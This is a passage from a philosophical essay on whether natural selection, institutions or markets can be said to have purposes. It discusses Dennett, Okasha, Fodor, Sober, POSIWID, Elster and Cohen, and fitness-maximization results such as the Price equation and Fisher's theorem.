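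To show how much calculation the intentional stance can save, Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on next, and otherwise it is off. In principle, someone could build a working computer out of such cells and have it play chess against itself. It would take about ten trillion cells, so at one millimetre per cell the screen would be three kilometres across. An observer could predict what it does perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand ticks. Another observer, who had worked out how to read the cells as a chess position, could do nearly as well by looking for White's best move.

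Treating selection as an agent saves much less effort. "Selection wants resistance" helps predict what happens to bacteria in a patient who is taking an antibiotic, so it describes a real pattern by Dennett's test. But "resistant cells leave more descendants while the drug is present" is hardly longer, and it also indicates that the trend may change when the patient stops taking the drug.

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees with Dennett that the physical stance misses the real patterns in natural selection. But he objects that the intentional stance attributes unnecessary "beliefs" to Mother Nature, who simply does what she "desires" to do. Changing the information available to a chess computer can change the move we should expect from it. Selection, however, consists of actual births and deaths, so it cannot be misinformed about them. Von Bülow proposes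 a simpler stance for selection processes because he thinks even the design stance is more elaborate than they require.

### Reasons without a reasoner

Dennett kept talking about Mother Nature because some traits have good reasons that no mind need ever have understood. For example, some ground-nesting birds flutter away from a predator as if they had a broken wing, and the predator follows them instead of finding the chicks. Neither the bird nor its ancestors need have understood why this works. Dennett says that Mother Nature recognised the reason, by which he means that nobody did, and he calls a reason of this kind a free-floating rationale. *Real Patterns* makes a similar point about birds' wings, which conform to the principles of aerodynamics although those principles need not be represented inside the bird.

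The rationale helps with prediction. A biologist who understands it will expect the bird to flutter away from the nest, mainly when it has eggs or chicks to protect. A sceptic can reply that the history of selection alone gives the same predictions, since birds that behaved this way lost fewer chicks. Neither description requires selection to have had anything in mind.

The step from well-designed organisms to a selection process with reasons can be set out as an argument:

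1. Biologists can reverse-engineer organisms as designs, by asking what each part is for.
2. A design implies a designer who had reasons for it.
3. Natural selection produced the designs of organisms.
4. So natural selection had reasons.

Advocates of intelligent design accept the first two premises and reject the third, because they think God was the designer. Dennett rejects the second in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book of the same name, with Godfrey-Smith's replies. Dennett calls the principle that there is no design without a designer a pre-Darwinian illusion, like the old principle that atoms are by definition unsplittable. He thinks biologists help creationists when they seem to deny that organisms are cleverly designed. He once overheard a medical student in a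 bar ask how anybody could believe in evolution after learning how intricate DNA's replication machinery is.

So Dennett can accept the conclusion only in a loose sense. There were reasons for what selection kept, but nobody had them. He still uses mind-like language, though. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) points out that he makes the intentional stance more basic than the design stance, so that we interpret even nature's designs through the intentional stance. This always leaves some freedom in how to read nature's purposes.

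Another way to reject the second premise is to define functions by their history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but pumping is their function because only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why there are hearts now. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, reports wide agreement among philosophers of biology that such accounts can explain literally what traits are for, whereas descriptions of agents making choices need further justification. Defining functions by their history is probably the best reply to the argument, because it keeps everything useful in the first premise. William Harvey was right about what the heart does for the body two centuries before Darwin, and his being right didn't depend on anything having wanted blood to circulate.

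The philosopher Alex Rosenberg rejects even the first premise. As Veit explains, Rosenberg holds that physics has ruled out purposes and that the physical facts fix all the facts, so there are no purposes in biology, human affairs or human thought. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help decide whether selection resembles an agent, because it denies purposes to people as well as to selection.

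### Where the agent is supposed to be

Samir Okasha denies that evolution is goal-directed but thinks biologists often do well to talk about agents. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the book distinguishes two ways of doing this that are easy to confuse. The first treats an evolved organism as the agent. A biologist might say that a cactus has the goal of surviving and that its spines are its strategy against animals that would eat it. The second treats natural selection itself as the agent, as Dennett does with Mother Nature. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and that the second often leads to confusion.

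Okasha thinks treating an organism as an agent is justified when it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its different traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. The spines, roots and waxy skin of a cactus all help the same plant survive and reproduce, so it makes sense to ask what the plant is "trying" to do. Okasha compares this with human agency, which also requires some unity, since it would be hard to explain people's actions by their goals if their motives never settled into one course of action.

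An organism's parts don't always serve the same purpose. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy, stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on their mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so these genes lose nothing when the pollen fails, and they gain if the plant makes more seeds instead. We can't sensibly call male sterility a goal of the plant, but Okasha says we can call it a goal of the mitochondrial genes, because it helps spread them. He is also wary of treating groups as agents, since their members usually have competing interests. The exceptions are groups like the most integrated insect colonies, whose members compete little.

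Natural selection is a weaker candidate for an agent than the plant. It spreads a sterility gene in the mitochondria, but it would also spread a gene in the cell nucleus that restored the pollen. If selection were an agent, it would have opposing goals. Okasha also denies that it reliably maximizes anything except under restrictive assumptions. According to Veit, Okasha worries that talk of Mother Nature reinforces the common mistake of picturing evolution as a directed process that leads to ever-higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms.

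Wilson thinks Okasha relies too heavily on unity of purpose to decide what counts as an agent. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason is enough to destroy that unity, hardly any organism is an agent. If some disunity is allowed, we could still treat the sterile plant as the agent and say that it tolerates, or has decided to tolerate, its mitochondrial genes. Wilson raises a similar question about red fire ants. Workers with two different versions of a certain gene kill queens that have two copies of the same version, probably recognising them by smell. We could say that the gene is eliminating a rival, or we could say that the workers are attacking queens that smell wrong, without attributing any goals to the gene.

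Wilson seems right that unity comes in degrees, and people are rarely fully unified either. But a looser standard of unity mainly makes it easier to count organisms as agents. It does not strengthen the case for natural selection, because selection has no body whose traits could have evolved to serve a common end.

### The watch

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha claims that organisms and genes invite talk of agency for the same reason, which is that both can have adaptations that serve a single purpose. In his review of the book, Birch objects that a watch should then invite such talk too, since all its parts contribute to telling the time. Yet we see a watch as a product of design, not as an agent, and nobody explains it by saying that it chose to move its hands.

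Birch thinks the watch lacks flexible behaviour. He describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers close the nest entrance every evening. Some seal it from the outside, which makes their sisters more likely to survive, and then die in the cold. The ants show no sadness as they leave, but an ant can do many different things, and what it does depends on its situation. Birch thinks this is genuinely like choice, and that we can judge it as better or worse for the ant's evolutionary interests.

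A gene does not make choices, and a stretch of DNA in a cell does not even control whether the cell uses it. When biologists write about a gene's strategy, Birch says, they usually mean a place in the genome where different versions of a gene, called alleles, can occur. They imagine the gene choosing which allele to be, when in fact one allele becomes more common in the population and others become rarer. Birch considers this a useful fiction because people can picture a choice much more easily than changing frequencies. He compares a story about organisms and genes with conflicting interests to a historical novel in which real people meet invented ones.

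If he is right, someone could defend "selection chose the resistant bacteria" as another useful fiction. But the choice would also be invented, so the description would give us no reason to expect selection to plan around an obstacle.

### Darwinian paranoia

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith warned that even fictions that look harmless are hard to give up. He called the view of evolution as a contest between agents with agendas "something of a trap". It often helps biologists find ideas, but he thought it misled them about how evolution fundamentally works. He called the extreme form Darwinian paranoia, the biologist Richard Francis's term for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome.

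One of his reasons, which Veit quotes at length, is that describing evolution as the pursuit of goals requires an agent that lasts. An agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations must still exist, at least as copies, when the goal is reached, and genes are the obvious candidates. But evolution can occur without anything so durable, even in a population where every individual is unique, as long as offspring resemble their parents to some extent.

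In the 2011 exchange, Dennett calls "Darwinian paranoia" a brilliant propaganda stroke, but complains that he expected the book to give many examples of biologists misled by thinking in terms of agents and found none. He points out that Godfrey-Smith uses the language of agents himself, for example when he describes cells whose independent activities are "suppressed" by the larger organism. Dennett also mentions a molecular biologist who studies the arms race between transposons, which are pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and the genetic elements that combat them. He says such a biologist finds strategic language valuable and would be amazed to learn that she had a disorder.

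The biologist David Queller, who also reviewed the book, defends the language with an example. He asks whether selection would favour an allele that makes its carrier help a full sibling have one extra offspring but causes a half sibling to have three fewer. A full model of the population takes a while to build, but someone who thinks of the allele as trying to spread only has to count likely copies. A full sibling shares a given rare allele with probability ½ and a half sibling with probability ¼, so the gain is $1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, the loss is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{4}$, and selection would not favour the allele. Queller accepts that this method does not help with genetic drift, the chance changes in how common alleles are, because drift has nothing like an agenda.

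Godfrey-Smith replies that he objects to the idea that evolution itself is a contest between lasting agents, and in particular to Dennett's claim that biologists should always ask who benefits. He does not object to adaptation or the search for optimal traits. His counterexample is a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli in which some asexual organisms carry allele A, others carry allele B, and the rest carry neither. Any organism with both alleles dies. Both alleles make their carriers produce a chemical that helps their neighbours but reduces the carriers' own reproduction. Suppose that A-carriers always meet B-carriers, while organisms with neither allele meet each other. If producing the chemical means one fewer offspring for the carrier and three more for its neighbour, each A-carrier and each B-carrier has a net gain of two offspring, and the others gain nothing. Both alleles spread,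 although no carrier ever helps another carrier of the same allele.

Someone who believed that altruism survives only when a hidden selfish gene collects the benefits would wrongly predict that it dies out in Godfrey-Smith's example, but someone who thought of A and B as trading partners would correctly predict that it survives. Godfrey-Smith answers that calling them partners adds nothing true to the fact that they meet and each benefits the other. He may be right, but that would make the description redundant rather than misleading. His example refutes one slogan about agents, but it doesn't show that thinking in terms of agents usually leads to mistakes.

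Veit tried to supply the bad examples that Dennett had asked for. He defines agential thinking as modelling an entity or process as making a choice to achieve a goal, and argues that it can stop biologists from thinking of other explanations. His main case is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a beaker of broth, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Other mutants then arise in the mat that benefit from the oxygen but make no glue. Biologists call these mutants cheats, and the mat collapses as they multiply.

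Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats could also save the mat's lineage. Because they don't stick, they can leave a doomed mat and start new ones, as seeds leave a plant. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups whose life cycle purged them. Veit thinks the idea looks almost obvious in hindsight, and suspects nobody had it earlier because the word "cheat" suggests a problem to get rid of. He also cites the biologist Corina Tarnita, who prefers to call the cells "producers" and "non-producers".

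The experiments are better evidence about bacteria than about language. Rainey and Kerr put "cheats" in the title of their paper, so the word did not stop them from reaching their results, and nobody has shown that biologists with a more neutral vocabulary would have reached them sooner. Veit's argument from psychology is stronger. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a large square, and viewers readily described the shapes as having intentions. If people see goals so easily, the feeling that a goal explains something is poor evidence that it does, and this applies to goals attributed to Mother Nature at least as much as to those attributed to a triangle.

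In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) thinks biologists should judge the idea of an agent by the testable predictions it helps them make. Scientists often find it useful to give things properties they don't have, as when those who study rabbit populations work with fractions of a rabbit. Gardner argues that a trait can have an optimum only relative to some agent's goal, though no real trait needs to have reached that optimum. According to Veit, Okasha replies that the popularity of a way of thinking does not prove that it is useful, especially if it is almost addictive.

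Gardner says biologists who use this tool must specify who the agent is and what its goal is. What is best for one animal may not be best for its social group, so a biologist who picks the wrong agent will look for the wrong behaviour. Genetically identical cells share the interests of the group they form, so a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can count either as an agent or as part of the body's response. Gardner accepts both descriptions because they lead to the same predictions. His agents are organisms, groups and physical pieces of DNA. He uses the theory of natural selection to choose among them and to identify the agent's goal, much as Dennett's travellers used it to make sense of the creatures on their planet.

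## When a purpose can be inferred from results

Biologists who treat an organism as an agent can get its goal from the theory of natural selection. Nothing comparable supplies a goal for selection itself, or for a market or a government department, so anyone who assigns one of them a goal has to infer it from the results. But every process has many results, most of which are not plausible purposes. A heart, for example, pumps blood, but it also makes noise and uses oxygen.

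A common way to decide which of a thing's effects is its function is to look at its history. On what philosophers call the selected-effect account, which Dong and Piccinini discuss in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to make noise, because selection favoured hearts for pumping.

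Dong and Piccinini think the selected-effect account gives the wrong answer about new traits. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, the ability helps immediately, but on this account it has no function until selection has acted on it. They prefer to define a function as a regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. "Regular" excludes flukes, such as a headache that sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. Their definition may suit physiology better, but it takes the goals as given, so it can't be used to find out what a process aims at. Another rival, the causal role account, counts anything a part does within a larger system as a function. This is too broad, because it would count producing heat as a function of neurons, along with signaling. The selected-effect account at least lets us infer something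 like a purpose from results without assuming that purpose.

### Two traits that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection cannot determine which of two linked traits was selected for. Suppose that every animal with a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and that every animal without one does neither. The animals that pump are then the same animals that thump, so they leave the same number of descendants. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini hold that selection can respond only to correlations between traits and reproductive success. Here the two correlations are identical, so it is hard to see how selection could favour one trait over the other.

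Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs Fodor's argument. The claim that selection favoured pumping and not thumping means that if hearts had done one without the other, silent pumpers would have spread and noisy non-pumpers would not. For this to be true, either selection must be a mind that aimed at pumping, or there must be laws about which traits selection favours. Selection has no mind, and Fodor says there are no such laws because whether a trait helps depends so much on circumstances. Being big, for example, is good for some creatures and bad for others. He concludes that selection never favoured one of the two traits and not the other.

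People who bred animals for better wool or more milk also got curly tails, floppy ears and piebald coats. We can ask breeders which of these traits they wanted, so we don't have to infer their purpose from the results.

Elliott Sober replies that Fodor has overlooked what biologists mean by "selection for". There is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, which is true of both pumping and thumping. There is selection *for* a trait only if it causes the greater fitness, which is true of pumping alone. Sober illustrates this with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green ones, separated by disks whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom because they are small, not because they are green, even though the small balls and the green balls are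 the same balls.

The reply requires a causal difference that an intervention could reveal. A biologist could muffle a heart without impairing its pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see how the animal fares. Geneticists do much the same with two genes that always occur together, by disabling one, then the other, then both. Researchers can't run such experiments on extinct animals, so claims about past selection are less secure, but weaker evidence doesn't imply that there is no fact about what was selected for.

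A harder example is Fodor's question of whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. The writer Steven Poole, who quotes the question, at first responded that these are the same trait in wild polar bears. An experimenter could still separate them by moving white bears to dark ground. If the bears then caught less prey, whiteness must have helped by matching the snow. But if no change to the animals or their surroundings could separate two descriptions, it would be a mistake to ask which of them selection favoured.

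Sober also rejects the claim about laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else, but there are still laws of gravity. Evolutionary biology has general results too, such as Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, selection will favour producing daughters in a population with more males than females. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, whereas a law of fitness would have to cover every kind of creature and every kind of environment. That may rule out a single law covering all traits, but Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, had already said that biologists don't need one, because they can describe many different circumstances that are each sufficient for selection to favour some trait.

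The claim about hearts may not need a law. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge, and they say this explanation doesn't require laws about mud. Sober asks why a claim about what selection favoured should require laws.

In a reply to critics written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they never denied that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, and they call such a denial preposterous. They object that selection cannot detect this fact, since it can't run experiments or look inside the animal. They add that Sober's definition makes the theory empty, because if "selection favoured pumping" just means that pumping caused reproductive success, then that success cannot explain why selection favoured pumping.

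Neither complaint seems to succeed. The toy can sort by size without detecting it. The theory is not empty either, because it uses what pumping did for earlier generations to explain a separate fact, that hearts are common now.

The comparison with breeders does have a limit, though. Two breeders might pick the same sheep every year, one for the wool and the other for the curly tails that come with it, and they would still want different things. With natural selection, what pumping and thumping each did for survival fully settles which one was favoured. Sober makes a related concession about his toy. Whether it selects for small balls or large ones depends on whether the user wants balls to reach the bottom or stay at the top, just as a cook sieving flour keeps the small particles and a prospector keeps the large ones. He thinks nature is unambiguous because selection favours whatever improves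 survival and reproduction. That standard determines which traits count as winners, but it doesn't make reproduction a goal of selection.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

We can ask the people who run a human institution what they are trying to do, but their answers may be self-serving. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations), proposed ignoring those answers. In a 1979 book he used the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car would develop other faults before the part arrived. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up less money in stock, but Beer considered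 it a system for not supplying spare parts. He concluded that observers impute purposes to systems, which is a milder view than the slogan suggests.

In 2025 Scott Alexander criticized the slogan with cases where it seems plainly false. A cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients is trying to cure as many as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian army is trying to win, but it has been stuck in a years-long stalemate because the Russian army is trying to beat it. New York's buses run to move people around, and the four billion pounds of carbon dioxide they emit are a side effect.

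Many readers defended the slogan, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title abbreviates it. One reader said that the hospital really is set up to cure 66% of patients, given its money and staff. Alexander predicted that if the cure rate were heading for 70%, the hospital would reject a proposal to bring it back to 66% by getting Dr. Smith to start drinking again. He made a similar argument about Iran's intelligence agency, which has often failed to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Unless we suppose that stopping Israel is the agency's purpose, he argued, we have no reason to expect it to question security staff and intercept messages rather than do something unrelated, such as gardening.

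This is close to Dennett's standard for the intentional stance, since it judges a purpose by the predictions it supports. It can count against hidden purposes as well as for stated ones. Another reader claimed that his government had deliberately raised house prices to benefit owners. Alexander answers that if this were the main cause in his own country, owners would support rules that let developers build taller, because these usually make land more valuable, but many owners oppose them. He thinks the wish to keep suburbs quiet explains more.

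The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at some other purpose. Alexander agrees, but says people should say that instead of the slogan, because the slogan presents one possible explanation as the only one.

Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, gives a fuller defence. He thinks goals belong to individuals and purposes to systems. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often want different things, so we can't find its purpose by averaging their goals. He also distinguishes bad results caused by hard constraints, like the difficulty of curing cancer, from those caused by incentives an institution could change. If a civil service says it exists to drive rapid innovation but rewards caution and slowness, its results are a better guide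 to its purpose than its statements.

Reddy's distinction works for the hospital and the army, but not for the buses. He suggests finding a system's purpose by asking what outcomes it reliably produces and what would be different without it. Buses reliably produce exhaust, and there would be less of it without them. To rule out exhaust as the purpose, we need to know which of the results leads the city to keep running buses.

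Leah Libresco Sargeant, another of Alexander's readers, proposed asking whether the system would switch to doing the good without the harm if it could. The hospital clearly would. Alexander found this interesting but doubted that a system always has one answer. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The donors and junior staff would support the change, but the chief executive would not. The charity's actions come from compromises between them.

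Sometimes there may be no single system whose purpose could be inferred. One reader had heard that San Francisco pays organisations to solve homelessness and that they profit when it continues. As Alexander understands it, some groups build shelters while others oppose forcing people into them, and their efforts cancel out. Each group does roughly what it says it does, so anyone who treats them as a single system for preserving homelessness will misunderstand both.

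The defence most relevant to blind processes came from a reader who cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows. Meadows thought we should infer a system's purpose from how it behaves. The reader added that some systems adapt when people push against them and continue towards the same result, even if nobody intended it. Alexander accepts this way of speaking about undesigned systems with no humans in them. When another reader applied it to Moloch, Alexander agreed that the phenomenon was worth discussing but doubted that "purpose" was the right word for what happens in a nuclear arms race between two countries. He was less cautious at the end of his 2014 essay, where he described Moloch as wanting us dead.

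### Benefits that keep a thing in place

Social scientists had already argued over which results explain a system's survival. Marxists often explained institutions by their benefits, saying for example that workers are divided because this helps employers. Jon Elster and G. A. Cohen, two philosophers sympathetic to Marx, disagreed about whether such explanations are legitimate. Both have essays on the question in *Analytical Marxism*, a collection edited by John Roemer (1986).

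Elster objects that a benefit may be an accident, or that the institution and its benefit may have a common cause. He takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne. In classical antiquity, subjects generally accepted their low position where inequality was severe. Their acceptance was useful to their rulers only there, since people would not have revolted against moderate inequality anyway. On Veyne's account, people were making peace with what they could not change, and the rulers' benefit had nothing to do with it. Because severe inequality produced both the acceptance and its usefulness, people could accept their position in every case where this would benefit their rulers without the benefit explaining why they did.

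For this reason, Elster thinks that anyone who explains an institution by its benefits should, in practice, show how those benefits feed back to keep it going. He describes how this might work for social mobility. When talented people from the lower class can rise, the country prospers. Prosperity creates more openings and also makes the regime seem legitimate, so people try to improve their own position instead of starting a revolution. More openings and more ambition then lead to more mobility. Elster doesn't think we can assume that something like natural selection provides such feedback loops in society, because social conditions usually change too fast for institutions to become well adapted to them.

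Cohen replies that we can know that a benefit explains something before we know how. Suppose small workshops in some industries grow into large factories whenever larger factories would cut costs, and only then. We can reasonably think that they grow because growth would cut costs. Perhaps managers saw the advantage, or competition removed the firms that stayed small. The explanation is that the industry was already one in which growth would bring savings. The savings themselves come after the growth, so they cannot have caused it.

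Cohen calls the generalization behind such an explanation a consequence law. If $A$ is the growth and $B$ the savings, it has the form

$$(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow A$$

In words, whenever $A$ would lead to $B$, $A$ occurs. In his best example, someone who knows no genetics but sees one insect species after another become resistant to pesticides will rightly conclude that the insects develop resistance because it protects them.

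Elster admits that this is hard to fault in principle, and his remaining objections are practical. He argues that capitalism arose only once, so there are too few cases to support a law about why it arises, and that researchers would do better to look for a mechanism than to collect more cases. Schwartz (1993) argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms is a better basis for functional explanation than Cohen's laws are. This seems right, because a complete feedback loop rules out the kind of coincidence in Veyne's example, and more cases of the same sort would not. The insect example is convincing partly because people have introduced many pesticides into many environments, which is almost an experiment. There is no comparable test of the effects of severe inequality in ancient cities.

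Cohen himself warns against inferring too much from a benefit. He imagines ten communities that will fall apart without a religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, because its members like his looks. Only that community survives. It needed a religion, but that need does not explain why it has one.

Selection can explain the makeup of a population by a benefit that none of its members had in mind. If one community becomes religious because it listens to a prophet, and the communities without a religion perish, that explains why the only surviving community is religious, but not why it listened to the prophet. Cohen draws the same distinction for firms. If some managers build large factories only for prestige, lower costs don't explain why any particular firm grew, but they may explain why the industry ends up with large factories.

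### A company whose product harms its users

Suppose a company runs an online game in which players pay for chances to win prizes, and one player in fifty ends up in serious debt. The debt may be an aim, if the company relies on indebted players to keep paying in the hope of winning their money back. It may be a by-product, if the company wants revenue and doesn't care where the money comes from. Or it may be a failure, if the company is trying to prevent debt with a spending limit that players evade by opening second accounts. All three explanations fit one player in fifty ending up in debt, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

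| Evidence | Debt is an aim | Debt is a by-product | Debt is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity pays off players' debts but leaves them free to spend | Players spend less, and the company starts offering them credit | Players spend as before, and the company does nothing | The company helps the charity find more players |
| Staff design a change that would prevent most debts but cut revenue by 2% | The company rejects it | The company rejects it | The company adopts it |
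| Staff discover the second accounts | They encourage them | They ignore them | They close them |
| Managers set internal targets | The targets reward keeping players who are chasing losses | The targets reward revenue alone | The targets reward a fall in debts |

The charity's intervention removes the debt but leaves the game and the players' freedom to spend, like silencing a heart without stopping it from pumping. If revenue doesn't fall, the company wasn't gaining from the debt itself. The proposed change costs money, so it is better evidence of concern about debt than a statement of regret.

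Internal records are useful too, although people can write them with a future lawsuit in mind. Alexander points out that we normally judge intentions partly by stated goals, plausible motives and who lobbied for a decision. When President Biden banned Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China, the ban alone could not rule out that he wanted to save the Chinese from buying bad chips. In the game company, records might show that a safety team was trying to reduce debt while the sales team tried to undo its work. The company would then have no single aim, as with the charity and its chief executive.

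Debt could also keep the game in its present form even if nobody intended it. Suppose software tests thousands of versions of the game and keeps whichever earns the most. One version has a button that invites losing players to double their next bet. Players who press it fall into debt, indebted players play more, revenue rises, and the software keeps the button. This is the kind of loop that Elster asked for. The company could test for it by showing the button to players whose losses it had capped at an affordable level. If the button still raised revenue just as much, the software was probably keeping it for another reason, perhaps because it made betting quicker. If the gain disappeared, debt would be a selected effect of the button, much as pumping is a selected effect of the heart.

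A debt collector might profit from the same players, but that would not help explain the button unless the profits influenced which version the software kept. Elster similarly argues that employers who benefited from hostility between English and Irish workers may not have started it.

If a manager then reads the test results and keeps the button, the process is no longer blind, because she foresees the debt and can stop it. She may still not want anyone to be in debt. Suppose the company found a button that earned as much without causing debt. Switching to it would suggest that she had only tolerated the harm for the revenue, while keeping the old button would make the case for calling debt an aim much stronger.

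## Whether natural selection maximizes anything

If natural selection has a goal, the obvious candidate is fitness, because selection favours whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce. Many biologists say that selection makes fitness as high as possible. In a textbook of behavioural ecology, Davies, Krebs and West write that natural selection should design individuals to maximize their fitness. Population geneticists, who calculate how gene frequencies change, are mostly sceptical. A. W. F. Edwards, for example, wrote in 2007 that it is misleading in general to describe evolution as a process that tends to increase fitness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), quotes both and looks for a way to reconcile the two fields.

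The dispute is relevant to whether selection is an optimizer because Yudkowsky's measure of optimization requires a consistent ranking of outcomes, and a quantity that selection always increased would provide one.

### The adaptive landscape

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over an adaptive landscape. Each point represents a possible make-up of a population, such as a mix of gene variants, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with that make-up. Selection pushes the population uphill, but the population may end up on a minor peak, separated from a higher one by a valley.

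*Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) explains that Wright expected random changes in gene frequencies to carry some small, partly isolated populations across the valley, after which selection would push them up the higher peak. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher argued with him for over thirty years. Fisher thought selection varies enough from year to year to shift large populations too, so small ones had no special importance. But even in Wright's picture, steady uphill selection doesn't reliably find the highest peak.

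There is a simple case in which selection provably pushes uphill. Take a gene with two variants, or alleles, A and a, and let $p$ be the frequency of A. Suppose that mating is random, that genotypes differ only in their chances of surviving to breed, and that the fitness of each genotype never changes. Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, derives Wright's formula for the change in $p$ over one generation:

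$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{2\overline{W}} \cdot \frac{d\overline{W}}{dp}$$

The last factor is the slope of the landscape, meaning how much mean fitness $\overline{W}$ would rise if A became slightly more common. The fraction in front of it is positive as long as both alleles are present. So A spreads if its spread would raise mean fitness, and declines if its spread would lower mean fitness.

One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects a person against malaria, but two copies cause anaemia. Suppose that people with no copy have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy have 1, and people with two copies have 0.2. If the allele starts out rare, selection makes it more common until it accounts for one in nine copies of the gene. Mean fitness is then about 0.91, the highest possible under random mating. Even then, about 79% of people have no protection against malaria and about 1% have anaemia.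 If everyone had exactly one copy, mean fitness would be 1, but this could not last, because a quarter of the children would inherit two copies and another quarter none.

### The Price equation

The landscape describes special cases. George Price, working at University College London, found an equation that covers any population and any measurable trait. Price (1970) applied it to gene frequencies and remarked that it was surprising nobody seemed to have noticed so simple a relation before. In its general form it is

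$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of the trait in parent $i$, such as its height, and $w_i$ is the number of offspring it leaves. The bars mark averages over all the parents, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if parents with high values of the trait tend to leave more offspring than average, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the trait makes no difference.

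The other term covers transmission. $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the average trait of parent $i$'s offspring and the parent's own trait, and $\mathrm{E}$ is an average over parents that gives more weight to those with more offspring. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes this term as the change that occurs because offspring do not perfectly resemble their parents. If tall parents have the most offspring but poor food stunts every child, the selection term is positive, but the transmission term is negative and may outweigh it.

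Price pointed out that the equation need not involve genes. Suppose that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and that nobody's IQ changes while taking it. The selection term then gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start the course and those who pass. If their IQs do change, the transmission term accounts for the change.

Because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, it is true of every population and cannot be evidence that selection tends towards anything in particular. *Price's equation made clear* notes that not every covariance is a case of selection. The trait $z$ can be anything measurable, including fitness. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the selection term for fitness is never negative in any species. Most of the mathematical support for the idea that selection always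 improves fitness comes from this fact.

### Fisher's theorem and a population that gets worse

Fisher had published a similar result in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He wrote that the rate of increase in the fitness of any organism equals "its genetic variance in fitness at that time", and he compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2024) calls Fisher's theorem perhaps the most interesting and certainly the most controversial part of classical population genetics.

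For about forty years, almost everyone took Fisher to mean that a population's mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, and so never falls. This holds if the types breed true and each type's fitness stays fixed, because the transmission term is then zero. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result for its own model. Without mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest original types remain.

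Natural selection does not always maximize the average number of offspring, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs, and their payoffs are numbers of offspring, who always behave like their parents. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defectors therefore have more offspring on average than cooperators, whatever the mix of the two, and as they spread, the population's average falls toward 1.

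If the population starts with 90% cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator nine times in ten, so its fitness is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$. A defector's fitness is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 4.6$. The mean fitness is $0.9 \times 2.7 + 0.1 \times 4.6 = 2.89$. The cooperators' share of the next generation is their share of all the offspring, $0.9 \times 2.7 / 2.89$, or about 84%.

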